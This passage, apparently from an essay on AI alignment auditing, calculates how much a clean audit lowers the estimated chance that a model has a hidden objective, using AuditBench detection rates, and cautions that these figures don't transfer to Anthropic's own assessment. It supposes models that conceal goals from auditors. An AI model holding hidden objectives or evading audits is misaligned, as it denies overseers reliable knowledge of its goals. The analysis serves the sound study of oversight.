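Suppose $p$ is 10%. If the audit has the 58.0% success rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result lowers the probability to 4.5%. If it has the 22.2% average success rate for the hardest group of models, a clean result lowers the probability only to 8.0%. These figures don't apply directly to Anthropic's assessment, which used different methods on different models. Calculating how much reassurance that assessment provides would require its success rate on hidden objectives like those that might arise in practice, and nobody knows what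 those would look like.
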